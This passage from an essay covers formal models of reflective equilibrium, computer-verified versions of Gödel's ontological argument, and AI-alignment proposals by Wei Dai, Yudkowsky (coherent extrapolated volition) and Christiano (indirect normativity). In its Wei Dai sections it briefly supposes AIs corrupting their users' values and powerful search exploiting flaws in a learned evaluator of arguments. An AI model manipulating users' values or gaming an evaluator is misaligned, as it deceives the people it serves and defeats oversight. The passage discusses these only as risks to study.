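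Suppose several witnesses in court independently answer the same yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and all the witnesses agree. The table shows the probability that they are right.

| Chance that each witness is right | One witness | Three who agree | Ten who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

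If each witness is slightly reliable, agreement among ten of them is strong evidence. If they are all guessing, their agreement is not evidence, and if they are wrong more often than right, it makes their answer less likely to be true. A person's moral judgments are also less independent than these witnesses, because many come from the same upbringing, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence even if each were reliable.

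Beisbart and Brun must therefore explain why a reasoner's judgments should have any credibility to begin with. They say that only some of the judgments that survive the process need this credibility, and that background theories about memory, perception or intuition can identify the ones that lack it. They also find it plausible that a normal person is reasonably good at telling which of her judgments are credible. They add that anyone who isn't a skeptic about justification must assume something like this.

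That assumption is reasonable, but making it concedes much of what Kelly and McGrath wanted to show. The killer is not normal in this respect, and the procedure would not reveal the difference. Beisbart and Brun think a general theory of justification should not try to specify which judgments are credible. They compare RE with reliabilism, which counts beliefs as justified if they come from a reliable process but does not specify which processes are reliable either. They also leave open how much independent credibility is enough, and assume that coherence can raise weak credibility to the level that justification requires.

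Their defense also changes the method's aim. Critics object that simplicity and respect for one's starting point are not signs of truth. Beisbart and Brun answer that RE provides the justification needed to understand a subject through a theory, which differs from the justification needed for knowledge. Understanding has several goals that can conflict, so someone may sensibly choose a moral principle that is easier to apply over a more accurate one. Beisbart and Brun also point out that superseded scientific theories still give some understanding of their subjects.

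This accounts for why philosophers often explore theories they don't expect to be final. It is less useful to someone who has to act. A person deciding whether to kill a stranger needs to know whether it is wrong, and a systematic theory that gets this wrong is dangerous however much it explains.

### McPherson's three tests

McPherson concludes that RE is "methodologically irrelevant". He argues that people look for a method in ethics because they doubt that ethical inquiry can succeed and because they disagree about how to conduct it. A good account of method should therefore answer the doubts (he calls this Vindication) and help settle the disagreements (Adjudication). It should also survive objections (Plausibility). He thinks Rawls's account fails all three tests.

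The doubts come from deep moral disagreement and from the influence of emotion, ideology and evolution on moral beliefs. Rawls could avoid them by saying that his method describes a person's moral outlook, since the description can be accurate even if the outlook is false. But most people who study ethics want to know what is right. Describing an outlook doesn't answer that question, and the doubts return if the description is then used to answer it. McPherson draws a comparison with someone who defends astrology against evidence from physics by insisting that only astrology can show whether astrology succeeds.

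Wide equilibrium can't adjudicate disputes because it takes in every reasonable argument, including arguments about method. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, has argued that evidence about the brain discredits judgments like the one against pushing the large man. McPherson thinks Greene is wrong, but the argument is reasonable enough that people using the method must consider it, and the method doesn't determine whether they should accept it. Scanlon considers this openness a strength.

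Under "Plausibility", McPherson objects that Rawls lets the reasoner's dispositions determine which revisions to make. He imagines Joe, who notices a conflict in his views on capital punishment and responds by forming a new belief about the value of art. If Joe is stably inclined to do this and approves of it on reflection, Rawls's method seems to allow it.

A formal model answers part of this critique. Under Beisbart, Betz and Brun's rules, Joe could not make that change, because it would not raise his score. The rules also settle some disputes about method, such as how much weight simplicity gets relative to fit. But somebody then has to defend those settings. Making the method precise means taking positions on McPherson's disagreements, which a vague method leaves open, and precision is no reason to think those positions are right.

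One could instead tell the reasoner to start from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways. Joe and the killer would then both be breaking the rules. McPherson calls this version a "hollow shell", because almost everyone who thinks ethical inquiry is possible accepts it, but they disagree about which judgments and revisions are reasonable. A programmer would have to say what "reasonable" means before a program could apply the instruction.

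McPherson also considers a more modest defense, that the method describes what is rational from a person's own point of view. Someone who believes that pain on future Tuesdays doesn't matter could make her views more coherent by her own standards, or she could switch to better views for no reason that she understands. Making her views more coherent seems more rational, even though switching would leave her closer to the truth. This is probably the best argument that equilibrium has some value whatever the inputs.

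But McPherson points out that the defense works only for people with fairly normal standards. Someone who trusts his moral judgments most when they are unstable and biased should, by his own standards, reject the method. McPherson also thinks of ethics as a shared project, like science, where researchers may ignore a crank whose views are consistent.

### Leaving out what peers dispute

Treating ethics as a shared project suggests a way to catch bad inputs without first deciding which judgments are true. In *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, Tersman (2024) proposes leaving out disputed verdicts. He bases this proposal on the debate about what people should do when their epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge, disagree with them. On the conciliatory view, two equally careful friends who get different totals for a restaurant bill should each become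 less confident. Tersman applies this view to ethics and, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart explain, holds that someone who knows that her peers dispute a judgment cannot treat it as a considered judgment.

Nearly everyone disagrees with the killer, so he would have to set his judgment aside if he regarded even some of them as peers. But he may think none of them are. If he believes everyone else is blind to an obvious duty, he has a reason, by his own standards, to consider them poor judges of morality. In reply to a similar worry, Tersman argues that people agree on some moral principles, and that there are ways to establish who is a peer even where disagreement is wide. He also argues that holding firm against a peer can be reasonable in other cases, but not when a person is trying to justify her moral views, as here.

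The proposal is better at catching the odd views of individuals than the prejudices of a whole society. If everyone in a society believes that animals have no moral standing, no peer disputes that judgment, so the proposal does not exclude it.

Tersman concedes a loss of evidence, and the trolley example shows how quickly that loss can become a problem. With Freivogel's weights, the reasoner in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model still reached Let Die when she set aside only Switch. If peers also dispute the footbridge verdict, she starts with Judge alone. That verdict becomes her whole theory, with a perfect score of 1, and she has no view on either trolley case. If they dispute all three verdicts, she starts with nothing, and four one-sentence theories tie for the best score: Judge, Footbridge, the negation of Switch and the negation of Let Die. She ends up accepting whichever one the program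 happens to choose, and again scores 1.

### What a correct program guarantees

An engineer could check every step of such a program and prove that it follows its rules, always stops, and calculates each score correctly. This would rule out Joe's kind of mistake and the slips people make when they reason by hand. The user would then know what follows from the inputs under the chosen rules, but whether she should believe the result would still depend on how credible the inputs were and whether the rules tended to lead to true conclusions.

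To find that out, she would need evidence from outside the run, such as a tested theory of when moral judgments are reliable. Beisbart and Brun would supply these as background theories, which a program could use to reject some of its inputs. But somebody would have to choose these theories too, or justify them by running the procedure again from further judgments. If a program with no errors were given the killer's judgments and nothing that conflicts with them, it would return them unchanged, with the highest possible score.

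## Computer-checked philosophy and Gödel's ontological argument

The Beisbart, Betz and Brun model takes its list of valid arguments as given. A person decides that Let Die implies Footbridge, and the program does not analyze the structure of either sentence. Other researchers write out a single philosophical argument in a formal language, including every definition, and use a computer to check whether the conclusion follows.

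Computer-checked philosophy uses three kinds of program. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. An automated theorem prover searches for proofs. A model finder looks for a small imaginary situation in which some sentences are true and others false. If the premises are true in that situation and the conclusion is false, the argument is invalid. If all the axioms are true in it, they are consistent.

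The argument they have studied most is a proof of God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1970 Gödel showed his notes to Dana Scott, another logician, and asked him to keep them confidential. Scott soon presented a slightly different version in a Princeton seminar. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) write in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that he is still embarrassed about having done so. A fuller manuscript, also dated 1970, later turned up among Gödel's papers.

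### Gödel's axioms

The argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A sentence is necessary if it is true in every possible world. Gödel's only undefined term is "positive", and a positive property is roughly one that a perfect being would have. His axioms are below, with names added.

| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | If two properties are positive, having both is positive. A footnote extends this to any number of properties. |
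| Opposites | For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both. |
| Permanence | A positive property is positive in every possible world. |
| Existence | Necessary existence is positive. |
| Inheritance | If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too. |

The argument also uses three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, every possible world contains something with that essence.

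### The contradiction in the 1970 manuscript

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that the theorem prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from these axioms in 2013. They needed a lot of time to understand its proof, and had to reconstruct it in Isabelle. In words, it comes to this:

1. Nothing could be different from itself. The property of being different from itself therefore necessarily implies every other property, since no possible thing has the first and lacks the second.
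2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is an essence of everything.
3. If a thing had necessary existence, every world would contain something with each of its essences, including the impossible one. So nothing could have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is then an impossible property too. It implies every property, including being identical to itself and being different from itself.
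5. Necessary existence is positive, by Existence, so both of those properties are positive, by Inheritance. But they are opposites, and Opposites allows only one of them to be positive.

Scott had avoided this without knowing it. He thought it natural to require that a thing have its essence, so he added that requirement to the definition of essence. Step 2 then fails, because nothing has the impossible property. Some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the same requirement, and nobody knows whether he meant to leave it out in 1970.

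How much of this was new is disputed. In *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list thread, Timothy Chow called the flaw a minor bug and wrote that people had already known of it and its fix. He thought Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had only noticed how bad it would be if left unrepaired. Benzmüller replied that he knew of no earlier report of the inconsistency. Both have a point. According to Benzmüller and Scott, the philosopher Robert Adams had already observed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, and that undesirable conclusions follow. Adams had thus reached step 2 but did not derive the contradiction.

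### Scott's version and modal collapse

Scott also replaced Conjunction with a simpler axiom, that being God-like is positive. The model finder Nitpick shows that his axioms are consistent by finding a model with one world and one being. The being is God-like, and the only positive property is the one it has.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized this version and verified the proof by computer. It goes as follows:

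1. A God-like being is possible. Otherwise being God-like would be an impossible property and would imply its own opposite. Both would then be positive, which Opposites rules out.
2. Suppose a God-like being exists in some world. All its properties are positive, because if one were not, its opposite would be, and the being would have that as well.
3. By Permanence, these properties are positive in every world, so any God-like being in any world has them all. Being God-like therefore implies each of them, which makes it an essence of the being.
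4. The being has necessary existence, since that is positive. So every world contains a God-like being, including ours.

Step 4 needs an assumption about which worlds are possible relative to which others. Gödel's proof is usually set in a strong logic called S5. The computer analysis showed that it is enough to assume a weaker condition, that if one world is possible relative to a second, the second is possible relative to the first. Without any such condition, Nitpick finds a counterexample with two worlds.

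The same axioms imply that every truth is necessary. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. Then everything, including the God-like being, has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. By step 3, being God-like implies that property in every world. Every world contains a God-like being, so it is raining in Vienna in every world. The same reasoning works for any truth, so nothing could have been otherwise. Philosophers call this modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out in 1987, and the provers confirmed it.

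Many people would count the collapse as a reason to reject an axiom. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted it. Thomson faced the same choice with the trolley problem. When a principle has an implication that looks wrong, one can reject the principle or accept the implication. The proof shows only that nobody can consistently accept all the axioms and deny the collapse.

### Versions without the collapse

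Later philosophers have blocked the rain argument at different steps. C. Anthony Anderson allowed both a property and its opposite to be neutral, and defined a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. Such a being can have the rain property without having it necessarily.

Melvin Fitting applied positivity to sets of things instead of concepts. When it is raining, the set of things with the rain property contains everything. That set can be positive in every world even if it isn't raining in every world. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019), in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, confirmed by computer that both versions avoid the collapse and found that they are closely related despite looking quite different.

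Srećko Kovač instead kept the axioms and restricted what counts as a property, which excludes "being such that it is raining".

One can also drop Permanence. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes had argued that the collapse follows in any theory where the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. An ultrafilter contains exactly one of each pair of opposites, the combination of any two of its members, and everything broader than a member. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes this with an example that has two worlds and one being. In each world, the positive properties are the ones the being has there, so the being is God-like in both worlds and exists necessarily. But it rains in only one of the worlds, so the rain is not necessary and there is no collapse.

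Benzmüller also proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, Permanence and modal collapse are equivalent. The rain property is then positive in exactly the worlds where it rains, so if Permanence makes it positive in every world, it rains in every world. Conversely, if every truth is necessary, so is the truth that a given property is positive. This narrows a vague dispute about what causes the collapse to the question of whether positive properties could have failed to be positive, which philosophers still have to settle.

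### Computational hermeneutics

Gödel wrote his argument in symbols. Most philosophers write in prose, and somebody has to translate it before a prover can do anything. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, propose doing this in a loop:

1. A person writes a rough formal version of the premises and the conclusion.
2. The computer tests whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are consistent. It can also test for circular reasoning and for premises that do no work.
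3. The person adds, drops or rewrites premises and definitions, or changes the logic itself, and returns to step 2.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller judge a formalization by two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. It should not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it should make as many intuitively good ones valid as possible. This resembles Goodman's account of logic, with the formalization in the role of the rules. Peregrin and Svoboda describe the goal as reflective equilibrium. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are more cautious with the term because they want a stopping rule that a computer could apply. They had not yet found one, and hoped to recast the task as a search for the highest-scoring formalization.

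They also adopt the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity and assume from the start that the author's conclusion follows from the premises. This is sensible for interpreting a text, but it means that when the computer finds a gap, the loop fills it with another assumption, even if the author simply made a mistake.

### Lowe's argument in seven rounds

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's worked example is an argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe that a necessary concrete being exists. Lowe identifies this being with God. His argument starts from abstract beings, such as numbers, and claims that they depend on something concrete. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took the argument through seven series of revisions. The table compares the first version with the last.

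| Assumption | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Some necessary abstract being exists | Yes | Reworded as "some being is abstract in every world" |
| All abstract beings are dependent | Yes | Yes |
| Every dependent being depends on an independent being | Yes | Yes |
| No contingent being explains a necessary one | Yes | Yes |
| The existence of a dependent being needs an explanation | Yes | Dropped |
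| Dependent beings cannot explain themselves | Yes | Dropped |
| Only what a dependent being depends on can explain it | Yes | Replaced by a definition that treats explaining a thing and being what it depends on as the same |
| A necessary being is | one that exists in every world | one that is abstract or concrete in every world |
| Whatever is abstract is abstract in every world | No | Yes |

In the first round, Isabelle proved that every possible world contains something concrete. But Nitpick found a counterexample to the main conclusion, with three beings and two worlds. One being is concrete in the first world and a different one in the second, so none is concrete in both.

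The last version closes this gap. It starts from a being that is abstract in every world. That being depends on some independent being, which therefore explains it. No contingent being can explain a necessary one, so the independent being is necessary, meaning that it is abstract or concrete in every world. It is not abstract in our world, because abstract beings are dependent. By the assumption in the last row, if it were abstract in some other world, it would also be abstract in ours. So it is concrete in every world.

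The argument relies heavily on the assumption in the last row, which was not among the premises of the first version. People added it. They also chose the definitions, the logic, which premises to drop and when to stop. The argument was already valid after the second series, but they continued for philosophical reasons and then picked one of several valid versions. The computer's role was to return a proof or a counterexample each time.

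Even a successful consistency check may show less than it seems to. Nitpick confirmed that the final assumptions are consistent, but its example has two worlds, neither of which is possible relative to itself or the other. Every claim that something is necessary is then trivially true, so the example contains a being that is "necessarily abstract" without being abstract. A more natural example also exists. It has one world, possible relative to itself, in which an abstract being depends on a concrete one. But someone told only that the assumptions are consistent would not know which kind of example Nitpick had found.

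### Language models and proof assistants in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote that two steps still relied on human ingenuity: writing the first formal version of an argument and thinking of its missing premises. Language models can now attempt both, but in the recent work on Gödel's argument they have mainly helped with proofs about axioms that people had already chosen.

Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open in 2025. The main one was whether the proof works in a logic called S4, in which one world can be possible relative to another without the reverse being true. In July 2026 Benzmüller suggested in a talk that current AI systems might help, and proofs followed within a day.

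He did not circulate them, because they seemed to rely on naming particular possible worlds, which Gödel's logic does not allow. Isabelle translates modal logic into a richer language that does allow it, so a proof that is correct in Isabelle may not correspond to any proof in the original logic. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026) describes a program that detects steps that name a world, and answers all three questions with proofs that avoid such steps. Isabelle and Lean both verified the results.

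The new proofs raised another question about what Gödel meant, which a proof assistant could not settle. His footnote to Conjunction allows "any number" of properties, and read literally that includes zero. The quickest proofs used the combination of no properties at all, which Benzmüller thought too trivial to convince anyone. He therefore read the footnote as requiring at least two different properties, and proved the answers again. Under this reading, the possibility of a God-like being no longer follows from one version of the axioms unless another clause is also narrowed.

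Björn Lindheim soon refuted a conjecture of Benzmüller's about what the detection program could miss, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. Within days the agents also settled three other points that Benzmüller had left open.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, turned the steps of these arguments into a test of 294 theorems for automated theorem provers, which are not language models. Six provers together proved 227 of the theorems (77%) within ten seconds and 232 (79%) within a minute. One prover went from 101 theorems to 213 when it used its developers' recommended mix of strategies. None of the six proved any of the ten statements that the 2025 paper had left open, although all ten have since turned out to be provable. A prover's failure is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion does not follow. The test starts from finished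 formulas, so it does not measure how well any system translates a philosopher's prose into formulas.

For some questions, neither provers nor model finders can give an answer. For example, provers found no proof that a God-like being is possible if Conjunction covers only two properties at a time, and Nitpick found no counterexample. Benzmüller, who used Claude to help with the formalization, showed in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* that all counterexamples are infinite, so Nitpick could not find one because it searches only finite models. His example has one being for each natural number. Every property that all but finitely many beings have is positive, and a further rule decides the remaining cases. For each being, the property of not being that one is therefore positive, because all the others have it. Each being lacks one of these properties, so none is God-like.

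### Fair translations and true axioms

A proof assistant can establish that the conclusion follows from Gödel's axioms as somebody has formalized them, but not that the formalization is faithful. Gödel's manuscript does not make clear whether positivity applies to concepts or to sets of things, and he and Scott never discussed it. The answer affects whether modal collapse follows. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, compare versions of the argument by whether they preserve Gödel's idea of God as the maximum of positive properties. This is a reasonable test of fidelity, but it depends on how one interprets Gödel and Leibniz, who influenced him.

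Whether the axioms are true is a separate question. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves theologians and philosophers to investigate the new versions that computers have helped to find. In the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, Scott's whole proof would be a single entry in the list of arguments. A reasoner could accept that God exists or give up an axiom. The Opposites axiom is an obvious candidate, since it requires that either being left-handed or not being left-handed be a positive property.

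Benzmüller and Scott also ran the argument with "negative" in place of "positive" throughout. Isabelle then verifies that an evil being necessarily exists, although under Gödel's own axioms no being could have all the negative properties. The evil being has the same properties as Gödel's God, because only the label has changed. The axioms determine how positive properties relate to one another, but they don't require those properties to be good.

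## Wei Dai's choice between coding philosophy and borrowing human judgment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, worries that a powerful AI may face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for it. He considers two ways to prepare for this and finds serious drawbacks in both. The AI's builders could try to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as a program. Or they could have the AI imitate, simulate or consult people, which would not require the builders to know how people do philosophy.

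### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. In his 2013 post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, he imagined an AI that manages the resources of the whole universe. To know which outcomes are valuable, it would need a theory of ethics, which depends on theories of consciousness and much else. If it wrongly concluded that computer programs cannot suffer, for example, it might run vast numbers of suffering ones. It would also need theories of knowledge and rational choice, or it might keep making bad decisions forever.

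In 2019 Dai listed five ways for things to go well, assuming nothing else about the AI goes wrong. The first three were his own, and other people had suggested the last two.

| Scenario | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| People solve all the important philosophical problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers make slow progress, and nobody can foresee every problem the AI will meet |
| People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in | Few people have tried, and they have made little visible progress |
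| The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulated people | It is hard to test a process that nobody understands |
| Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before colonizing space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on the questions | Agreement on this scale is hard to reach and keep |
| AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right | AIs may corrupt the users' values before they find the answers |

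Dai thinks any of these would be hard to carry out without something going wrong, given competition between AI developers and the weaknesses of human judgment. He does not say that any of them is impossible.

A commenter called Shmi objected that arguments of the form "there are only so many ways" usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that if people work on a problem for some time and all the plausible approaches look difficult, the problem probably is difficult. Shmi accepted this, but replied that quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions even though, in Shmi's view, it is still mathematically inconsistent. AI alignment might likewise succeed with its philosophical foundations unfinished.

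Another commenter, William_S, asked whether people need the right answers or only answers good enough for a pretty good future, which might be much easier to find. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to work more on philosophy, since a lot of value is at stake, but not as a reason to think the future is doomed without it. That seems the right conclusion, because the argument includes no estimate of how wrong an AI could be about ethics before the results became terrible.

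One reader of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* would have been happy with an AI that made life on Earth better and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people who settled in space from running private simulated hells. To stop them, even this more modest AI would need some view about which simulations contain suffering.

### White-box and black-box AI

Dai's 2013 post sorts AI designs by how much their builders understand. The builders of what Dai calls a normative AI solve philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers. The builders of a white-box metaphilosophical AI understand philosophy well enough to specify it as an algorithm. A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers, and its builders don't need to know what doing philosophy is.

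A white-box AI needs an explicit procedure for the whole of philosophy, including the parts the formal models leave out. The Beisbart, Betz and Brun model does not provide one, because somebody has to give it the sentences and arguments. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai thought the white-box approach might be the most promising. So few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was beyond human ability. But he saw no clear hints about how to proceed, and was not optimistic.

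Wei Dai had two objections to black-box designs. The first was that people cannot easily test or debug something they do not understand. The second was that some of these designs require the AI to become extremely powerful before it can work out what its philosophers would conclude. Nobody could test those designs safely, and the AI might cause a disaster before it had any philosophical competence.

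In the comments on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, one reader defended the black box. If engineers had already built whole brain emulations (computer simulations of particular people's brains), they could put a team of emulated philosophers into a program and give the AI the goal of doing whatever the program eventually recommends. The AI would protect the program and the world around it while the philosophers took as long as they needed. Engineers could test the emulations separately and test the AI on simpler programs with known results.

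This answers much of the worry about testing. Dai's remaining objection was that an AI that had to wait for accurate brain emulations would probably come too late, because he found it fairly convincing that engineers would build brain-inspired AI or crude emulations first. The team of philosophers might also disagree or make mistakes, and the design leaves them to deal with that.

Dai has also described an intermediate option, in which an AI's builders use their partial understanding of philosophy to help it learn from human philosophers. Training a language model on philosophical writing is roughly an example of this if the trainers have some idea of which examples are good and why.

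### What Dai thinks philosophy is

Dai starts *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. A question may be confusing because it is unlike anything a person has met before. Dai notes that machine-learning systems handle such inputs badly, extrapolating from their training in an essentially random way. People sometimes notice that they are confused and start to reason instead of confidently applying their usual habits, as they can when they ask whether insects matter morally.

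A reader suggested that a machine could imitate confusion with probabilities. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, the machine becomes almost certain that it always will. One tail makes it less certain, and it starts to explore. This reproduces some of what confusion does, but only when the machine already represents the relevant possibilities. It has no obvious way to produce a possibility that nobody gave it, such as Thomson's case in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself.

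According to *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is very slow. People have therefore used it mainly to find faster methods for particular subjects. For example, they used it to work out how science should proceed, rather than to answer each scientific question. Dai suggests using philosophy to find a faster method for philosophy itself.

Wei Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof that others can check can end a debate. In philosophy, every argument may have a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough to settle every question.

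Dai compares this with the General Turing Machine, an unusual kind of computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints an answer and stops, but a General Turing Machine may keep changing what it has printed. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and the last answer is correct, even if it never stops running.

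Suppose the machine has to find out whether some other program will ever finish. It prints "no" and then runs the program. If the program finishes, the machine changes its answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once and is always right in the end, but someone who sees "no" cannot tell whether that answer is final.

Thomson's readers were in a similar position in 1985. They could not have known that she would reverse her verdict on the bystander in 2008, and even after she did, nobody could be sure that she would not change her mind again. By contrast, the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model always stops, because its list of sentences and arguments never grows.

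The comparison with Schmidhuber's machine also assumes that philosophers would eventually stop changing their answers and that their final answers would be right. Dai's description of philosophy doesn't guarantee either.

If people have such a machine and cannot take it apart, Dai sees two things they could do. They could protect it, by halting technological progress or by having AIs take their goals from simulated people in a safe environment. Or they could train an AI to imitate its behavior. To explain why imitation is difficult, he divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

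1. Proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
2. Evaluating the ones already proposed
3. Updating a hidden mental state in response, which changes how one does the first two

For Thomson, the first part includes inventing the bystander's third option, and the second includes judging what the new case implies about the original one. The third is whatever change in her between 1985 and 2008 made her more willing to give up the verdict than the principle.

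Dai thinks an AI might learn the second part from examples of human evaluations. The first is harder because there are few examples of people having important new ideas, and the third is harder still because nobody can observe the hidden state. Learning only how people evaluate arguments, then using a powerful search to find the arguments that score highest, may turn up arguments that exploit mistakes in the learned evaluation. Dai does not see how anyone could be confident of avoiding disaster in the long run without the other two parts.

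Under this division, the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model has only the second part, and its weights never change in response to what the reasoner learns.

One reader complained that the three parts describe choosing a chess move just as well. The complaint is fair, since a chess player also thinks of moves, evaluates them and learns from the result. The model shows why philosophy is hard to imitate, but it is much too general to serve as a program.

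AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to be more specific by identifying philosophical reasoning with the mental algorithms people use to divide a complex system into parts they can study separately. It proposes to formalize those algorithms. Physicists can work without studying psychology, for example, because earlier philosophical work separated the two subjects. This plausibly explains how new sciences begin, but it is less clear how it would help Thomson decide whether to keep her verdict or her principle, since she had already divided the problem into its parts.

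### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some proposals try to avoid describing philosophical reasoning by referring to what people would conclude if they reasoned well. The best known is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out an objective for what he called Friendly AI.

The proposal depends on a distinction between what someone decides and what he wants. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He decides on box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew too.

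Yudkowsky applies this to humanity as a whole. The encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes his definition, in which our volition is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to "the people we wished we were". The AI is to follow this volition only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the conditions more concretely. The AI predicts what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knows, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control. It then acts on the wishes that most of them would share. Arbital recommends this goal only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

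These conditions specify whose views count, how those people would differ from their present selves, and what to do with the results, but not how the imagined people should reason. The AI has to predict which arguments would persuade them, and whether they would keep a principle or a verdict when the two conflict. Programming some of the conditions also requires philosophical judgment. A person may wish to be both more compassionate and tougher, and the phrase "the people we wished we were" does not determine which wish counts.

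Suppose the imagined people reason by Thagard and Verbeurgt's simplest method, in which the order of the sentences can lead to either of Thomson's two positions. If half of them use one order and half use the other, they all still agree that the judge must not have the innocent person executed and that the bystander must not push the large man, but they disagree about the switch. The AI would act on the two shared verdicts and have no instruction about the switch.

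This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement if the AI can leave a question alone. But if it is standing at the switch, doing nothing lets five people die and follows the view of the side that thinks it should do nothing.

The order of arguments also creates a problem within one person. If Fred would reach different views depending on what he heard first, there is no single fact about what he would want after considering everything. His views might also never settle, if each return to an old argument changed his mind again. The programmers could choose one order for him, but then they would partly determine his volition. Or they could have the AI try many orders and keep only the conclusions common to all. That avoids an arbitrary choice, but the more orders the AI tries, the fewer conclusions they may have in common. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, even agents that started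 with the same rule often ended with different ones.

Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up farther together" might help them agree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that repeats its prediction for humanity as a whole and finds the desires that converge. If the imagined people influence each other between rounds, they may well agree more, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents did when they shared their verdicts. But what they agree on may then depend on who spoke first.

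### Indirect normativity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make a similar idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means that an AI's builders specify a process that would determine its values instead of stating those values outright. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate way to control an AI, but he believed it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

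Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea in one line. For any possible world *w*, let

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The AI should then choose the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of U(*w*) given *a*. Nobody has to write down U as a list of values.

Christiano's formalization replaces the phrase "an idealized process of reflection" with computer code. The code describes a particular imagined person who can think for a very long time with a computer's help. At the end she outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize. Christiano later explained that the definition is precise in the sense that anyone who ran the code for long enough would get that number.

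In practice nobody could run it for long enough, so the AI would have to reason about what the result would be. People can reason this way about some calculations. For example, they can tell that the product of the first trillion whole numbers is even without multiplying them. But predicting what a person would conclude after thinking about ethics for a million years is much harder, and Christiano acknowledged that an AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that the imagined person's circumstances would be very unlike those of any real person.

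The code leaves no room for interpretation, unlike the phrase "the people we wished we were", but it specifies only the person and her surroundings. She supplies the principles, the cases, the standard of success and the decision to stop, so the code is not an explicit procedure for philosophy. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* therefore classes Christiano's design as a black box. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs in the same class, because it also relies on human reasoning that its builders do not describe.

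The code returns exactly one number even if the order of arguments matters. Suppose the person has to rate a world in which AIs turn trolleys away from five people and toward one. She may rate it 1 if she thinks about the switch first and ends with Thomson's 1985 position, or 0 if she thinks about the judge first and ends with the 2008 position. The AI would receive one of these ratings with no sign that a small change in what she read first would have produced the other. Yudkowsky's proposal at least treats divergence as a reason not to act.

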